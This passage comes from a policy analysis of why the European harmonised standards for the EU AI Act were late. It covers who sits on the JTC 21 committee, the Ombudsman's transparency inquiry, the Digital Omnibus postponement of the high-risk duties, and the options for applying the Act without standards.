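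Carnegie's advice on organising the standards has been partly addressed. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted a map matching standards to types of AI and their uses, and wanted each sector to identify which of its existing standards already met the Act's requirements. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with the detail of their technical requirements, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. The later draft of EN 18286 has an annex on how it relates to the other harmonised standards and how to select technical specifications. It also lets providers build on their existing systems, so a medical device maker that follows ISO 13485, the industry's quality management standard, can add the AI requirements to its current processes. But EN 18286 applies to every sector, so a hiring firm and a device maker start from the same general text and adapt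 it themselves.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The dispute over the meaning of risk makes it important to know who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they took part or whom others described as members. It found 143:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
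| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 percent. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative, while Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees. The organisation acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It saw no reason to expect bias in who reported their membership online, but consultants may have more to gain than civil servants from advertising the work.

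The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put JTC 21's membership at more than 200 and agreed that industry had the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. But a year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that a questionnaire launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025 had shown that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The Commission did not give a response rate, and the results are on an internal platform.

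Differences in classification could explain much of the disagreement. If everyone in the "others" row worked independently or for a public authority, the groups outside industry would make up 45 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's list. Moving seven of the 24 consultants into the "independent" category would then give those groups a majority. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays them, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

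A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Civil society makes up a smaller share of the national committees that publish their membership than of JTC 21. It had 4 percent of the French committee and two of the 89 members in the United Kingdom. The organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment receive EU funding to take part but have no vote.

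Some interest groups have influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needed. This is a reasonable objection to barring industry experts, but not to telling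 the public who employs them. The Commission did not know their employers either, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission also applied its narrow reading of the 2024 court ruling on disclosure to the agendas and minutes of meetings. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting about the legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

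Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. The finding concerns the Commission's supervision, not how any standard balances rights against other interests. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

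## Why the standards were late, and what should follow

The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025, which gave CEN and CENELEC about 23 months. Pouget and Zuhdi wrote that a standard usually takes about three years. By that estimate, the deadline was about a year too short from the start. CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard, EN 18286, in June 2026, about a month past the three-year mark.

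The match is partly luck, because JTC 21 had existed since June 2021, and counting from its founding gives five years instead of three. EN 18286 was also the fastest of the requested standards. All the others were still in development when the European Parliament's research service updated its timeline on 21 October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission's own average is longer than Carnegie's. In October 2026 it proposed changes that would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A standard that took six years from the request would be finished in May 2029, after even the postponed parts of the AI Act have started to apply.

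| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by 30 April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| 30 April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| 31 August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the last quarter of 2026 |
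| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk rules |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve EN 18286 |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

Published accounts disagree about some of the 2026 dates. The Parliament's research service says the Omnibus was adopted on 29 May, but the official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The research service also lists EN 18286 as appearing in October, which is when the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) gives June as the approval date, and Digital Policy Alert dates the finished standard to 12 July.

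Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the major standards that were unfinished in July 2026, including those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. In December 2025, JTC 21 expected to send out one draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight the following month, but by July these were three separate drafts. A companion draft on accuracy and robustness was no longer on the list of major projects. "In development" can mean anything from a rough draft to a text awaiting a vote, so some of these standards may be much closer to completion than others.

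### What held the drafters up

EN 18286 is a useful test of the explanations for the delay. It describes how a provider should run its organisation, so its drafters didn't have to invent a way to measure bias or robustness, but they still missed both deadlines. The working group unanimously agreed on its text on 14 October 2025, according to the November 2025 issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The enquiry and approval then took about eight months. To finish by 30 April 2025 at that pace, the group would have needed an agreed text by the end of August 2024, seven weeks after the EU published the final Act.

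The second deadline was even less realistic. The Commission set it only ten weeks in advance, and the enquiry on EN 18286 alone lasted twelve weeks. The timetable is enough to explain why CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, but not why most of the standards were still unfinished more than a year later.

The standards were late partly because they required consensus. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The working group on risk management was then dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, according to the December issue of ETUC's newsletter.

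Commission officials at the same meeting gave another reason, linking the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. This explanation suits the Commission, which had set the deadlines, but there is evidence for it. The newsletter carried an appeal for more contributions to the dataset standard, which did not yet have a working draft. Some of the committee's effort also went into subjects outside the ten areas in the Commission's request. By July 2026 the committee had published a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, while the requested standards on risk management and datasets were still unfinished. The technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work had tried to limit such work in September 2025 by pausing new projects that were not directly linked to the request.

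Some standards fell further behind than others partly because their subjects are new and complex. The dataset standard has to define metrics for qualities such as representativeness, and the bias standard has to specify how to measure and treat bias. Neither had a working draft when EN 18286 was already out for enquiry. The cybersecurity draft was further along, but the Commission found that it needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite in late 2025. This cause is hard to separate from the shortage of experts, since a difficult subject needs more of them and fewer people are qualified.

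Pouget and Zuhdi had pointed to novelty and complexity, and reported that CEN and CENELEC felt they lacked the expertise to set thresholds for fundamental rights. They could have used their three-year figure to warn about the deadline but did not. Their argument did not depend on how JTC 21 was staffed or how it reached agreement.

### Faster drafting

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC explained that if the enquiry vote was positive, they could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

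A few people who know a text well can finish it faster than a large committee. National bodies still vote on the draft, and anyone can comment through them. But some experts in the working groups had concerns about the decisions, and the chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan to take those concerns into account.

Concern about consensus is well founded here. A consumer group might point out during the enquiry that a draft lets providers ignore a common kind of bias. If the vote is positive anyway, the correction can wait for the second version, while the first may already give providers a presumption of conformity. The Commission could refuse to cite the first version, but that would cause the delay the measures were meant to avoid. CEN and CENELEC promised to begin work on the next version immediately after publication, but by Carnegie's figures, standards often take more than five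 years to update.

To finish the risk management standard sooner, the working group set aside earlier contributions for a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. Such a catalogue could supply some of the guidance that Pouget and Zuhdi found missing.

It is too early to say how much time the measures saved. The target was the last quarter of 2026, and three weeks into it CEN and CENELEC had finished only one requested standard, EN 18286. Its working group had agreed on the text on the day the October board meeting began, so the new drafting group played no part in it. However, the Commission said it would check every requested standard before its enquiry, when the drafters can still fix problems fairly easily, and this may prevent late rejections.

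### Moving the deadline

In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards and other support were available, with a final date after which the duties would apply regardless. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. For sensitive uses such as hiring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products covered by their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

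Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also remove a bad incentive, because under the original proposal companies with experts on JTC 21 could have delayed their own legal duties by delaying the standards. But the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again.

Industry's main argument for postponement was that firms would otherwise have to meet duties without standards or guidance on how to do so. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called this a "compliance cliff". The trade association wanted a separate, fast-tracked law for the new dates, so that legislators could review the Act's content without time pressure. Legislators kept the new dates and the changes to content in one law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on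 AI* (2026).

Kilian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 organisations about how much time firms need once they have a standard. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* that businesses consistently report needing at least 12 months to comply with a single standard. Firms have a reason to give high estimates, and 23 organisations is a small sample, but even a somewhat lower figure would have been a problem under the old timetable. If CEN and CENELEC had delivered everything by 31 August 2025, firms would have had 11 months before the duties began. The Commission took about three months to assess and cite EN 18286, and a similar wait would have left firms eight months with a cited standard.

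The new timetable is tight as well. A 12-month preparation period for a hiring system had to start by 2 December 2026. EN 18286 was ready seven weeks before that date, but the other standards were still in development on 21 October. EN 18286 took a year to go from the working group's agreement to citation. If another standard takes as long, a text agreed in December 2026 will reach the Official Journal just as the duties begin. Firms can start work from a draft or a published standard, but they may have to redo some of that work if the text changes or the Commission declines to cite the standard.

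The delay harms people affected by the AI systems it covers, including systems that analyse CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications. Experts and members of the European Parliament told Euronews (2025) that they regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier.

For some systems, the effect of the postponement will last beyond December 2027. If a provider lawfully places one unit of a system on the market before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A provider could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years on these terms. The postponement gives providers 16 more months to put systems on the market before the duties apply.

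### Applying the Act without standards

The consumer group ANEC wanted the Act to apply even if the standards weren't ready. The legal argument for this is strong. As Laura Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, the Act can legally apply without standards, though it needs national authorities to enforce it.

This option would suit some systems better than others. Without a standard, the provider of a hiring system would mainly lose a clear method and the presumption of conformity. It could still test for large gaps between men and women, record the results and correct the worst problems. A provider of facial recognition would also have to find a notified body. Authorities might decide similar cases differently, as Pouget warned in 2023. The Omnibus cites the same risk as a reason to have standards and guidance in time.

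Common specifications could reduce that risk without waiting for JTC 21 to agree. The missed deadlines are one ground on which the European Commission may write them, and Pouget and Zuhdi had suggested them for decisions about fundamental rights. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to use this power, and stressed the value of specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society.

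Staffing would be another obstacle. About a dozen officials reviewed the draft standards in February 2025, and writing specifications for the remaining areas would be a much larger job. The Commission would probably have to draw on the same small pool of experts as JTC 21. It could more realistically write specifications only where the committee is stuck or the question is political, such as how much unequal treatment should trigger an investigation.

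The Commission can also issue guidance, which is quicker. The Omnibus requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 to help makers of regulated products combine the Act with their existing safety rules. Those makers will have a year to use the guidelines. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for hiring systems.

### Changing the duties

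In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main problems are in its design rather than its dates. JTC 21 is writing standards for sectors as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education, and she argues that a standard that works in healthcare may mean almost nothing in another sector. A provider that could not comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still be waiting for it in 2027. Raposo also disputes that complicated rules protect people better, arguing that uncertainty favours companies with the money and lawyers to deal with it.

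Raposo's criticism of general standards is close to Carnegie's, but she draws a different conclusion. Pouget and Zuhdi wanted narrower standards that would make the existing duties workable. Raposo objects to overregulation and to the demands on high-risk systems themselves, but she does not specify which duties she would remove, which makes her proposal hard to assess. Removing the duty to use appropriate data, for instance, would spare JTC 21 from writing a difficult standard, but a biased hiring system would still do the same harm.

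Raposo calls the changes in the Omnibus "more cosmetic than real". This is fair for the hiring provider, whose essential requirements stay almost the same, but other companies get more relief. Makers of machinery will follow AI requirements written into their own sector's law. Other product makers may be exempted from particular duties where their safety laws already give at least equal protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Small firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" can use simpler documentation.

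The Omnibus also gives the standards bodies more work. The Commission must now ask them, "without undue delay", for standards or similar documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. These are supposed to build on the cited AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### Regulators who were late too

Pouget and Zuhdi wanted expert regulators and auditors partly in case the standards were vague. These were not in place when the standards were late. The Act's chapter on governance has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Omnibus cites both the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Caroli considers the member states' delays in creating these authorities more important than the missing standards, because no one can enforce the Act properly without them.

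If she is right, ANEC's option would also have had limited effect. If the duties had applied in August 2026, they would have bound providers, but some countries might have had no authority ready to check a hiring system or answer a provider's questions. Postponement gives governments time to fix this, but they still have to find qualified staff. JTC 21, the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies all need people who understand both AI and product regulation, and companies are competing for them too.

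The Omnibus addresses part of the problem. Its preamble calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the funding to the normal budget process. The Omnibus also lets notified bodies already approved under certain product safety laws assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months after it entered into force. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin, so the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act by then. Raposo doubts there will be enough bodies with the necessary competence.
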